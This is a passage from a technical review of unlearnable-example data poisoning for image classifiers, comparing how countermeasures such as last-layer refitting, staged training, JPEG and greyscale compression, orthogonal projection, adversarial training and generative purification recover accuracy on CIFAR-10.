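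The four datasets that involve error-minimising noise rank lowest. With the class-wise form of this noise, all 60 saved networks had worse features than an untrained network.

### When useful features appear and disappear

The point in training at which the features are best depends on the poisoning method. Under adversarial poisoning and the neural tangent attack, the features improved throughout training. With adversarial poisoning, the final network reached nearly 70% accuracy when given a new last layer, although its accuracy with the original last layer had fallen below chance. Under class-wise random noise and autoregressive noise, the features were best in the first epochs and then deteriorated.

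In 2022, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18s for 100 epochs and recorded the peak and final clean test accuracy of the networks with their own last layer. The table shows these figures beside the 2023 accuracies with a refitted last layer, in per cent.

| Training data | Peak, original last layer | Final, original last layer | Best refitted last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, class-wise | 66.58 | 11.64 | 66.79 |
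| Adversarial poisoning, targeted | 57.30 | 8.15 | 69.99 |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 33.77 | 32.83 | 39.56 |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 33.22 | 19.19 | 34.09 |
| Four-region noise, class-wise | 24.51 | 11.45 | 48.09 |

Under class-wise random noise, the network's peak accuracy was almost the same as the best accuracy obtained by refitting its last layer on clean images. At its peak, the network's own last layer was apparently using the available features about as well as a refitted layer could. The later collapse therefore involved a loss of features.

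With four-region noise, by contrast, the network's own accuracy never exceeded 24.51%, but a new layer reached 48.09%, so the original last layer left useful features unused from early on. Sample-wise error-minimising noise produced hardly any rise and fall. The comparison is approximate because the two experiments used different training schedules and the new layer learned from a tenth as many images as the original.

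*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar sequence for a ResNet-18 trained on robust error-minimising noise. Training and test accuracy both rose for the first three epochs. Training accuracy then climbed steeply while test accuracy fell. The average gradient in one of the early layers also dropped quickly to a low level, as the theory of gradient starvation predicts.

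Dang and colleagues conclude that networks learn both the picture and the perturbation at first, and only the perturbation later. This fits class-wise random noise well, but it is only weakly true for robust error-minimising noise, where the best refitted last layer was just five points better than one fitted on random features. The last layer could therefore use little of whatever the network learned about the pictures in those early epochs.

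### What a refitted layer can and cannot show

The new layer learns from clean images with correct labels, so its accuracy measures what a linear classifier can extract from the poisoned network's features, not how much the network relied on them. For random and autoregressive noise, the best accuracy comes from an early epoch, so it does not describe the finished network. The highest accuracy, 69.99%, is far below the 94.37% of a ResNet-18 trained on clean data.

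A low result is not conclusive either. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. By fitting a classifier on features selected from all layers, they improved accuracy on the worst-affected groups in several standard benchmarks of natural shortcuts. A network trained on error-minimising noise might likewise have useful features in its middle layers that the usual test would miss.

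Last-layer retraining also works best if a network learns its features separately, so that the new layer can raise the weight of one and lower that of another. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this separation as one of the main arguments for the method. Separate features may be rare under robust error-minimising noise, where the network seems to need each perturbation together with its own picture. If a feature responds only to that combination, reweighting it cannot separate the picture from the perturbation.

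Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also point out that every poisoned network had a lower test loss after refitting than the network with random weights, and treat this as further evidence of useful features. But the random network's loss was 2.379, worse than the 2.303 of uniform guessing. Its new layer must have been overconfident, which is unsurprising when it fits 5,130 parameters to 5,000 images. A lower loss than the random network's is therefore weak evidence of useful features, and the network trained on class-wise error-minimising noise had a lower loss (2.037) despite being less accurate.

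For adversarial poisoning, the high accuracy does not show what kind of features the network learned. The targeted form leads the network to connect brittle frog features with the label "cat". If it then classified every clean frog as a cat, and made the corresponding mistake for every other class, reassigning its ten outputs to the right classes would make it perfect without changing any features. A new last layer can do this, so the 69.99% might depend largely on brittle features in the perturbations and less on the visible content of the training pictures. The relabelling experiment by Fowl and colleagues supports this explanation, since the network learned well from such images once their labels matched the perturbations.

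Tests of a network's outputs can give the opposite impression. In *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) added class perturbations to clean test images and measured the accuracy of poisoned ResNet-18s. Accuracy was 100% for autoregressive noise and 99.99% for four-region noise when the perturbation matched the image's class, but fell to 0% and 0.25%, respectively, when it belonged to a different class.

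They take this as a sign that the networks learn the perturbation and no useful features, but the outputs show only that the perturbation decides the answer whenever it is present. Four-region noise determined the outputs almost perfectly in this test, yet at some point in training the network's features supported 48.09% accuracy. CUDA, the class-wise blur, determined the outputs less reliably. The network classified 6.38% of images correctly when they had a blur from the wrong class, and misclassified almost 7% when they had the right one.

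### Other architectures and datasets

The ranking of the methods depends partly on the network. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the test with two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The table gives the best refitted accuracy, in per cent, for five of the datasets.

| Training data | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 35.97 | 35.69 | 48.08 | 37.40 |
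| Adversarial poisoning | 69.99 | 64.73 | 71.70 | 68.97 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 66.79 | 72.08 | 62.19 | 55.58 |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73 | 36.98 | 40.12 | 60.53 |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 39.56 | 37.84 | 41.08 | 49.57 |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 34.09 | 30.47 | 36.32 | 44.90 |

Adversarial poisoning leaves good features in all four networks. Autoregressive noise does so in the ResNet-18 and the vision transformer, but VGG-16 learned almost nothing beyond random features from it, and GoogLeNet ended up with worse ones. (The transformer's 60.53% is also the published figure for the neural tangent attack, to the second decimal, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

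The vision transformer gained at least seven points over random weights on every dataset, including those with error-minimising noise. This may be because the data owner computed that noise on convolutional surrogates, although the transformer also retained more from noise made without a surrogate, such as the one-pixel shortcut. GoogLeNet's random features already reach 48.08%, perhaps because there are 1,024 of them, so poisoned training has to achieve more to improve on them.

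The quality of the features also depends on the original dataset. On photographs of house numbers, adversarial poisoning left features good enough for 87.06% accuracy, compared with 32.05% for random weights. Class-wise random noise gave only 27.35% on these photographs, although it had left good features on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the same noise gave 47.41% and sample-wise error-minimising noise gave 16.12%, compared with 8.13% for random weights and 74.14% for a network trained normally on clean data. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, no poisoned network exceeded 23.30%, but the new layer had only about 50 clean images per class to learn from.

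### Speed of learning as a predictor

If a network learns useful features only until it has fitted the perturbation, perturbations that it fits sooner should leave less time to learn them. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this in 2022 on 25 perturbed versions of CIFAR-10. They measured speed by the first epoch in which the training loss fell below 0.5, which happened by epoch 10 for nearly 85% of the datasets. Peak clean accuracy tended to be lower when the loss fell below 0.5 earlier.

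Part of this relation is built into the measurement. When a perturbation has little effect, the network has to learn the pictures to reduce its loss, so training is slow and accuracy is high for the same reason. One attack that only changed colours left 86.93% final accuracy, which makes it more like ordinary data than a slowly learned shortcut. The informative cases are datasets that all end in failure. The number of squares in region noise provides a series of these:

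| Squares per image | Peak accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.83 | 74.79 |
| 2 | 34.96 | 31.14 |
| 4 | 24.51 | 11.45 |
| 16 | 24.54 | 20.32 |
| 64 | 33.21 | 13.00 |
| 128 | 44.26 | 12.22 |
| 1,024 | 66.58 | 11.64 |

From 64 squares upwards, the final accuracy is almost constant, but the peak doubles as the pattern gets finer. All these patterns are fully predictive and have the same budget, so the difference probably comes from how easily a convolutional network picks them up. A single square fails because three coin tosses determine its colour, which gives only eight possible colours for ten classes, so some classes must share one.

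How often an adversarial attack fools trained networks predicts the damage much less well. Perturbations from 250 steps of projected gradient descent fooled four independently trained networks 91.70% of the time on average, and a ResNet-18 trained on them had a final accuracy of 8.15%. Another attack, which combined changes in colour, shape and pixel values, fooled the same four networks 91.13% of the time, but training on its images still gave 80.00% accuracy.

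Stopping training early can preserve the high peak accuracy, but only if the validation images are clean, and images held out from the poisoned collection are not. For the 250-step perturbations, stopping at epoch 8 would have given 57.3% accuracy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call this defence passive because trainers commonly keep the version of a network with the best validation accuracy anyway.

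### Staged training

Dang and colleagues tried to extend the early phase instead of stopping training at its end. They first tested which layers matter most. They took a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 and copied either its first two or its last two residual blocks, the groups of layers that make up the network, into a network with random weights. They froze the copied blocks and trained the rest on unlearnable data. Accuracy on clean test data was higher when the copied blocks were the first two.

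They infer that early layers pick up the perturbation first and pass it on to later ones, which is plausible because later layers can only work with what they receive. However, the early layers had been trained on clean versions of the same pictures, which a real trainer would not have, and this training may have led those layers to filter out much of the perturbation.

The remedy, progressive staged training, monitors the network and slows down its early layers when it starts to fit the perturbation. After each epoch, the program performs these steps:

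1. Compute the last-layer features of 1,000 training images and reduce them to two dimensions with t-SNE.
2. Calculate a clustering score, which rises as the classes move apart and become more compact.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold, return to the network saved after the previous epoch and raise an alarm count $\tau$ by one.
4. Multiply the learning rate of layer $i$, out of $l$ layers, by

$$\alpha_i=1-\frac{1}{1+e^{\,i/(\beta\tau)-l}}.$$

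The factor is close to 0 for layers numbered well below $\beta\tau l$ and close to 1 for layers numbered well above it. On CIFAR-10, Dang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so the first alarm almost stops learning in the first half of the network while the second half continues to learn. The algorithm then counts no further alarms.

The table gives their results for ResNet-18 without special augmentation, next to the refitted accuracies from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. All values are clean test accuracies in per cent.

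| Training data | Ordinary training | Staged training | Best refitted last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial poisoning | 6.82 | 82.48 | 69.99 |
| Autoregressive noise | 18.43 | 82.11 | 58.73 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 21.86 | 82.11 | 41.02 |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 19.93 | 58.63 | 39.56 |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 9.39 | 46.29 | 34.09 |
| Synthetic linear noise | 13.67 | 42.73 | 43.31 |

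On data poisoned with robust error-minimising noise, ordinary training produced features hardly better than random ones, but staged training reached 82.11% accuracy on the same kind of data without any clean training images. The images were therefore still learnable, and the poor features came from the way ordinary training proceeded. When Dang and colleagues returned the network to ordinary training after the alarm, its clean accuracy collapsed again, so a network that has learned useful features can still lose them while the perturbation remains to be learned.

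The method lowered accuracy on clean data, from 92.41% to 82.43% for ResNet-18 and from 95.04% to 59.02% for DenseNet-121. Networks also cluster their classes as they learn from clean data, so this clustering probably triggers the method there too. Results on poisoned data vary just as much between architectures. With sample-wise error-minimising noise, one wide residual network reached 37.43% accuracy and another 79.43%.

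Adding random colour changes and a final round of fine-tuning to staged training brought ResNet-18 to 87.05% on this noise and 93.79% on clean data. But colour changes alone, with ordinary training, gave 60.03% on the same noise, slightly more than staged training alone. Using the full method's results as evidence about early layers therefore requires separating the effect of staged training from that of the colour changes.

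### Which layers are responsible for natural shortcuts

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each part of a network contributes to the damage from a shortcut. One of their shortcuts was a visible digit in the corner of each CIFAR-10 image that matched the image's class. They trained two networks together, with some layers shared. The shared layers learned from one kind of data, and the second network's remaining layers learned from the other.

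This allowed them to separate two processes in a given group of layers. "Encoding" is the part of the damage that disappears when those layers learn from clean data and the other layers learn from data with the shortcut. "Forgetting" is the part that remains when those layers learn from data with the shortcut and the others learn from clean data. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut and deep layers mostly forget the features that work on clean data.

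When a ResNet-18 was trained from scratch with a strong digit that matched the class in all but about one in 128 images, its error on clean data rose from 7.0% to 48.4%. The last layer accounted for 73.9% of the forgetting. By their definition, a last layer trained on clean data would remove that share of the extra error and bring the total error down to about 17.8%. What they call forgetting in the last layer is thus mainly a failure to use features that are still present, which is also what deep feature reweighting detects.

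This network encoded the shortcut in later layers than the word "shallow" suggests. The first layer and the next two groups of residual blocks contributed only 18.4%, while the last two groups contributed 81.8%. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, clean early blocks helped noticeably, although they made up no more of the network than the early layers did here. The results probably differ because the shortcuts differ. A network needs several layers to assemble the shape of a digit, whereas its first filters can respond to a faint texture that covers the whole image.

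Two other differences limit what these results imply for unlearnable data. The digit sometimes contradicted the label, unlike the perturbations in a fully poisoned dataset, and this probably helped the network keep useful features, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments. Tsoy and Konstantinov's clean layers learned from the whole clean dataset throughout training, while the new layers in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' test had 5,000 images and fixed features. The study still supports the idea that a large drop in accuracy can come mostly from the last layer, but researchers have to determine separately which layers encode each kind of shortcut.

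### The failure that each method causes

Of the three possible failures, adversarial poisoning comes closest to the one in which the network has useful features at the end of training but its last layer fails to use them. The match is inexact because the below-chance accuracy and the pattern of errors show that the last layer does use these features, but connects them with the wrong classes. The neural tangent attack also leaves features that improve until the end of training, but the network relies mostly on the perturbation, so the last layer probably makes little use of them. In both cases the features are also poorer than those from clean training, so the last layer's failure to use them properly explains only part of the lost accuracy.

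With class-wise random noise on CIFAR-10, the network learns useful features and then loses them, which is the second kind of failure. Autoregressive noise does the same to a ResNet-18. In VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, useful features hardly appeared at any point, which is the first kind.

All tested forms of error-minimising noise mostly prevent convolutional networks from forming useful last-layer features. Synthetic linear noise largely does the same. The effect is less clear for the vision transformer, because its features were 7 to 12 points better than random ones after training on error-minimising noise.

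Four-region noise and the one-pixel shortcut fall in between. Their best refitted accuracies are about 12 points above those for random weights, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe the one-pixel network's features during training as no better than random. That network probably learned few useful features and soon lost them. These experiments predate PIL and MI-UE, so it is still unknown which failure those two methods cause.

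## Removing the perturbation or training against it

Countermeasures against unlearnable data can also show how the perturbations work. If destroying one property of the perturbations lets the network do well on clean test images, the damage depended on that property. Most countermeasures also remove some of the image content, so the network should be compared with one trained on clean images that went through the same treatment.

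### Greyscale and JPEG compression

In *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023), Liu, Zhao and Larson showed that simple compression of the training images weakens twelve kinds of unlearnable data. Networks trained on the compressed images averaged 81.73% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images. The best treatment depends on the type of noise. Converting the images to greyscale raised accuracy from 21.05% to 93.01% for error-minimising noise, but only from 8.17% to 9.11% for targeted adversarial poisoning. Accuracy recovered less on ImageNet photographs.

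Liu and colleagues, who developed PIL, ran similar tests on a ResNet-18. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Lower JPEG quality means stronger compression.

| Training data | Flips and crops only | Greyscale | JPEG 90 | JPEG 50 | JPEG 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.45 | 88.84 | 90.99 | 87.87 | 83.90 |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.82 | 89.15 | 25.75 | 55.12 | 80.94 |
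| Synthetic linear noise | 23.92 | 82.79 | 26.17 | 34.72 | 79.34 |
| Neural tangent attack | 30.22 | 70.55 | 41.57 | 63.48 | 74.64 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 23.24 | 69.35 | 67.21 | 82.85 | 82.79 |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.57 | 38.38 | 53.53 | 86.53 | 83.35 |
| Adversarial poisoning, targeted | 19.11 | 19.38 | 20.10 | 78.69 | 83.14 |
| Self-ensemble protection | 8.94 | 9.61 | 12.18 | 83.08 | 82.43 |
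| PIL | 12.87 | 17.01 | 35.26 | 50.87 | 76.71 |

Greyscale conversion replaces the red, green and blue values of a pixel with a single weighted sum, usually

$$0.299\,R+0.587\,G+0.114\,B.$$

Grayscale conversion replaces a pixel's red, green and blue values with the sum 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. A perturbation that adds 8 to red and subtracts 4 from green changes this sum by only 0.04, so the conversion removes almost all of it. Adding 8 to all three values changes the sum by 8, so the conversion preserves that perturbation in full.

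With error-minimising noise, the greyscale network did as well as one trained on clean greyscale images, so nearly all the harm must have come from colour differences. Synthetic linear noise also lost most of its effect, although greyscale conversion does not remove it. If the noise in the three channels is independent, about two thirds of its strength remains. The network probably recovered because photographs vary much more in brightness than in colour, so natural variation obscures noise in the brightness more than noise in the colours.

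Shuffling the three colour channels at random had a similar but weaker effect. It raised accuracy to 57.64% for error-minimising noise and 73.04% for synthetic linear noise, but left it at 13.56% for adversarial poisoning and 10.88% for PIL. Random rotations or changes of perspective made little difference, with accuracy no higher than 31.42% for any of the eight methods in the table.

JPEG compression mainly removes fine detail. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds each pattern's strength to a multiple of a fixed step. In the standard brightness table at quality 50, the step is 16 for the block's average and 99 for its finest pattern. At quality 10, the steps are 80 and 255.

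A perturbation within the standard budget of 8/255 can change the strength of the finest pattern in a block by at most about 53. Photographs contain little of this pattern, so at JPEG quality 10 its strength rounds to zero with or without the perturbation. The same budget can change the coefficient for the block's average by up to 64. This coefficient takes many different values in photographs, so even a change smaller than the quantization step can make it round to a different multiple of that step.

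Synthetic linear noise may resist JPEG compression so well because its patches are 8 by 8 pixels, the size of a JPEG block. If the patches and blocks line up, the noise typically shifts a block's average brightness term by about 25. JPEG rounds this term to a multiple of a quantization step. With a step of 16, the shift nearly always changes the rounded value. With a step of 40 (quality 20), it does so in about 60% of blocks, and with a step of 80, in about 30%. Accuracy at these settings was 34.72%, 54.04% and 79.34%, respectively.

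Even light compression weakened autoregressive noise, whose rule relates each pixel to its immediate neighbours, and raised accuracy from 17.57% to 53.53%. Adversarial poisoning and self-ensemble protection withstood light compression but had lost most of their effect by quality 50.

In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson trace these differences to how much the surrogate model was trained: surrogates with little training produce smooth perturbations that differ between colour channels, and fully trained surrogates produce fine-grained ones. Error-minimising noise and adversarial poisoning fit this account well.

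PIL resists both greyscale conversion and moderate compression, so an effective perturbation needs neither colour differences nor fine detail. This resistance probably comes from its linear surrogate. Gradient descent builds the weights of a linear classifier from weighted sums of training photographs, in which the three colour channels look alike and neighbouring pixels have similar values. Perturbations that follow the signs of such weights would therefore brighten or darken broad areas, and changes of that kind survive both treatments.

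Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, that noise based on linear separability is more robust, but the results for MI-UE are evidence against it. MI-UE's perturbed images are almost perfectly linearly separable, yet Zhu and colleagues measured 84.99% accuracy at JPEG quality 30, close to the 88.17% for clean images. However, for error-minimising noise at the same quality, they measured 86.30%, while Liu and colleagues measured 70.94%, so results at moderate compression depend on details of the set-up. At quality 10, the two papers' results for the methods they share differ by at most about five percentage points.

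### Orthogonal projection

Compression tests whether colour or fine detail matters. Orthogonal projection, a countermeasure that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests whether the network depends on a linear shortcut. It has four steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the perturbed images, which takes 20 passes over CIFAR-10.
2. Factor the classifier's weight matrix as $W=QR$. The ten columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same directions as the ten sets of class weights.
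3. Remove those directions from every image by computing $x_r=x-QQ^{\top}x$.
4. Train a new network on the projected images.

After the third step, every set of class weights has a product of zero with every image, so the linear classifier can no longer tell any two images apart. Suppose the data owner added a class-wise perturbation $v$ that lies entirely in the removed directions. Then $QQ^{\top}v=v$, and

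$$(I-QQ^{\top})(x+v)=(I-QQ^{\top})x.$$

The perturbation disappears, and the image loses only ten of its 3,072 dimensions. In practice, the fitted classifier recovers such perturbations quite well. For synthetic linear noise and the one-pixel shortcut, its weights look almost the same as the perturbations.

The table gives clean test accuracies in per cent for ResNet-18.

| Training data | No countermeasure (Sandoval-Segura and colleagues) | Projection (Sandoval-Segura and colleagues) | Projection (Zhu and colleagues) |
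|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.37 | 90.16 | 88.82 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 10.03 | 90.37 | not reported |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 14.49 | 89.98 | not reported |
| Synthetic linear noise | 25.75 | 87.99 | not reported |
| One-pixel shortcut | 15.35 | 87.94 | not reported |
| Neural tangent attack | 40.78 | 82.21 | 78.14 |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 24.56 | 65.17 | 71.70 |
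| Robust error-minimising noise | 26.86 | 25.83 | 29.61 |
| Adversarial poisoning, targeted | 7.96 | 14.74 | not reported |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.77 | 13.03 | 84.69 |
| MI-UE | not reported | not reported | 19.29 |

For class-wise noise and synthetic linear noise, removing ten directions brought the network to within about two points of one trained on projected clean images, which is close to proof that a linear shortcut caused the damage. The same operation achieved almost nothing against adversarial poisoning and robust error-minimising noise. These are also the two kinds that networks mostly ignored when Liu and colleagues moved the perturbations to other images.

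The higher of the two conflicting linear fits to the neural tangent attack's images (31.48% and 95.02%) is more likely to reflect the data, because projection could hardly have restored accuracy to 82.21% if a linear model were unable to find the pattern. The lower figure may come from a failed fit.

MI-UE's result of 19.29% is harder to explain, because its images are easy to separate. Removing one classifier's ten directions may leave harmful perturbations behind, because sample-wise noise can encode the class in many more than ten directions, and a network can also use patterns that no linear model detects. Repeating the projection until no linear classifier could fit the images would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

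### The disagreement about autoregressive noise

The two groups report 13.03% and 84.69% for autoregressive noise. Their results differ by less than seven points on the three other kinds of noise that both tested with projection, so a general difference in training is unlikely to explain the gap.

The lower figure is more to be expected because, in both papers, a linear model classified images with autoregressive noise about as badly as it classified clean images. The directions it found therefore could not have contained much of the noise. Zhu and colleagues do not give their projection settings.

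One possible cause is a side effect of the subtraction. The removed part, $QQ^{\top}x$, is a mixture of the classifier's weight patterns, which can look like fine-grained noise if the classifier has overfitted. Subtracting them could disrupt the relation between neighbouring pixels, much as light JPEG compression does. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a longer linear fit often made the projection less effective, so the length of the fit affects the result, but not always in the direction that would support this explanation. Fits of different lengths on the same autoregressive images could settle the question. Until that test is done, the 84.69% result is weak evidence that this noise acts as a linear shortcut.

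### The guarantee behind adversarial training

Adversarial training does not try to identify the perturbation. With $x'_i=x_i+\delta_i$ for the released image and $\varepsilon_a$ for the trainer's own budget, it looks for

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_a}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'_i+\eta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Tao, Feng and colleagues proved in 2021 that this protects against unlearnable data when the trainer's budget is at least as large as the data owner's. The core of the argument is short. The data owner moved each image by at most $\varepsilon$, so the clean original $x_i=x'_i-\delta_i$ is itself one of the changed images that the trainer's attack could produce. Its loss therefore cannot exceed the worst loss within the budget:

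$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;\le\;\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'_i+\eta),\,y_i\big).$$

Averaging over all images shows that the loss on clean images is at most the adversarial loss on perturbed ones. Tao and colleagues state the result for whole distributions. As Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe it, the data owner may choose the worst distribution within a fixed ∞-Wasserstein distance of the clean one, so no part of the data moves further than that distance.

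The bound is useful only if training makes the right-hand side small. If a network correctly classifies 60% of the perturbed images under the worst possible attack, the bound guarantees only that it correctly classifies at least 60% of the clean originals. In practice, adversarial training also approximates the maximum with a few gradient steps, so even a low measured loss does not strictly guarantee a low clean loss.

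Results in practice are better than the bound guarantees. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on eleven unlearnable datasets, using a three-step attack at 8/255. On nine of them, it reached between 84.09% and 87.07% accuracy, compared with 87.16% for clean data trained the same way. The exceptions were the one-pixel shortcut (11.77%) and its combination with error-minimising noise (12.22%). Both change a pixel by far more than 8/255, so the clean original lies outside the set of images the attack can produce.

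### Smaller budgets and noise that resists

Varying the trainer's budget gives more information than a single test at full strength. The table shows clean test accuracies that Zhu and colleagues measured in 2026. The data owner's budget is 8/255 except for autoregressive noise, which in its original form has a different kind of limit on its size.

| Training data | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
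|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 | 85.10 |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.41 | 92.45 | 89.81 | 87.09 | 84.54 |
| Neural tangent attack | 23.11 | 87.87 | 88.36 | 86.27 | 84.22 |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.17 | 52.81 | 84.29 | 85.42 | 84.57 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 11.21 | 22.48 | 88.14 | 85.48 | 82.70 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 22.94 | 30.64 | 39.45 | 81.91 | 85.99 |
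| Stable error-minimising noise | 14.78 | 19.41 | 29.77 | 86.82 | 85.99 |
| ENTF | 91.96 | 81.38 | 77.95 | 76.84 | 75.72 |
| MI-UE | 9.95 | 17.39 | 31.79 | 45.55 | 70.56 |

The margin calculation for a two-class linear classifier, used above for FGSM, gives a rough idea of what to expect. After the trainer's attack, the perturbation still contributes at most

$$(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_a)\sum_i|w_i|.$$

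At 2/255 up to three quarters of the shortcut remains, at 4/255 half, and at 8/255 nothing.

Several methods stop working well below this limit. Autoregressive noise has no effect at 2/255, and adversarial poisoning loses nearly all its effect between 2/255 and 4/255. PIL is similar, although a linear shortcut aligned with its classifier should be the ideal case for the calculation. Liu and colleagues measured 78.15% accuracy for PIL and 88.31% for clean data at 2/255. At 8/255, the figures were 79.25% and 80.59%. The guarantee of Tao and colleagues does not apply at budgets this small, so something else must explain these recoveries. A network can probably stop relying on a shortcut that is still present once the shortcut becomes less useful than the picture.

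Robust error-minimising noise includes the trainer's attack in its own objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_a}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The data owner looks for perturbations that keep the loss small even under an attack designed to raise it. Finding them takes over 15 hours on CIFAR-10, according to Liu and colleagues, compared with less than half an hour for ordinary error-minimising noise. The resulting noise still works at 4/255 but not at 6/255. Stable error-minimising noise, a later method with the same purpose, has the same limit but does more damage below it.

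ENTF ("entangled features") behaves differently from all the others. It is nearly harmless under ordinary training, but under adversarial training it lowers accuracy by 9 to 12 points at every budget. Zhu and colleagues describe it as ineffective against small budgets, but their own figures at 2/255 are 81.38% accuracy with ENTF and 91.95% with clean data. ENTF cannot be an easy shortcut of the usual kind, because a network under ordinary training would have learned it.

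MI-UE does the most damage at the larger budgets, although its surrogate is trained without any attack. At 6/255 it limited accuracy to 45.55%, while accuracy stayed above 80% with every other method except ENTF. Even at 8/255 it lowered accuracy by 14.54 points. The published experiments do not establish why. Its loss groups the features of each class very tightly, which may leave a wide margin for an attack to overcome, but the linear calculation rules out a shortcut at 8/255.

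These results are consistent with the bound of Tao and colleagues, under which the clean loss is at most the adversarial loss on the perturbed images. A data owner can still do harm by keeping that adversarial loss high. Zhu and colleagues do not report how well their networks withstood attack on the perturbed training set, which would show how large a clean loss the bound allowed.

### Adversarial training and brittle features

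Fowl and colleagues propose that adversarial poisoning works through brittle features. If so, adversarial training should remove the damage once the trainer's budget is large enough. It did, with accuracy rising to 88.14% at a budget of 4/255.

However, adversarial training works just as well against autoregressive noise, which the data owner generates without looking at any natural image. A faint synthetic pattern is also brittle, because a small change can erase it. Recovery under adversarial training therefore shows that the network relied on a faint signal, but not whether that signal was a feature of real frogs or trucks. The relabelling experiment and the pattern of wrong answers are much better evidence for brittle natural features.

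Some methods for making data unlearnable still work against adversarial training. Whether a feature is brittle depends on the perturbation budget, and a pattern that the data owner adds with a budget of 8/255 can withstand an attack of 4/255. When robust error-minimising noise succeeds at that level, the network may therefore still be relying on the added pattern.

During training, an attack of the full 8/255 can subtract the whole perturbation and return the clean image, so a feature that exists only in the perturbation cannot be robustly useful. ENTF still lowers accuracy by 9 points and MI-UE by 15, so these losses must have another cause. The trainer's attack may be too weak to find the right change, or the perturbations may make the image's own robust features harder to learn. A stronger attack during training would restore accuracy in the first case but not in the second.

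The UER defence uses strong augmentations chosen to raise the loss. Zhu and colleagues measured 93.32% accuracy with UER against autoregressive noise, about the same as for clean data, but between 67% and 71% against adversarial poisoning, MI-UE, robust noise and stable noise. No single way of raising the loss has removed the damage from every poisoning method.

### Purification with generative models

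A trainer can also use a generative model to redraw the images before training on them. A diffusion model adds enough random noise to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise step by step. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a small code and reconstructs the image from it, which tends to lose faint patterns.

In the 2026 comparison by Zhu and colleagues, three such methods worked on all eight kinds of unlearnable data they tested. AVA, which uses a diffusion model, gave accuracies between 85.13% and 88.72%, compared with 89.15% on clean data. D-VAE, a variational autoencoder, gave between 84.86% and 91.49%, compared with 93.29% on clean data. LE, another diffusion method, gave between 84.30% and 90.93%, compared with 92.32% on clean data. MI-UE was again the most resistant, but a trainer who tried all three methods could still reach 86.18%.

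Purification is a weaker causal test than compression because it changes many properties of the image at once. A generative model trained on clean photographs can also add detail that the perturbed image lacked, so some of the recovered accuracy could come from that model's training data.

### What the recovered accuracy proves

Greyscale conversion and JPEG compression are not learned from data, so they cannot add information about cars or frogs. Anything a network learns about the content of the treated images was already in the perturbed ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unlearnable examples "inevitably preserve visual features".

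A network's first layer computes weighted sums of the red, green and blue values, and those weights can have the proportions 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114 in every filter. An ordinary ResNet-18 with such filters would convert the image to greyscale itself. Some choice of parameters would therefore make the same architecture, given the coloured images with error-minimising noise, compute the same function as the network that reached 89.15%.

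Those images therefore contain enough information, and the network has enough capacity, to exceed the 24.82% that ordinary training reaches. Ordinary training falls short because gradient descent finds a different set of parameters, which fits the training labels by using the colour of the noise.

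## Poisoning only part of the training data

When every training image is perturbed, a network can fit all the labels without learning to recognise what the images show. Clean images make this impossible, because the network has to use their content to classify them. Training sets often include some clean images, since few data owners control a whole dataset. The poisoned images might then damage what the network learns from the clean ones, or they might add nothing. Telling which requires comparing the network with one trained on the clean images alone.

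### Mixtures of clean and poisoned images

Yu and colleagues made this comparison with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | 20% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 80% poisoned | 90% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean part alone | 93.9 | 92.4 | 86.5 | 82.6 |
| With error-minimising noise | 94.1 | 92.8 | 86.8 | 85.2 |
| With adversarial poisoning | 93.7 | 92.2 | 88.2 | 85.3 |
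| With synthetic linear noise | 94.0 | 92.9 | 86.3 | 85.7 |

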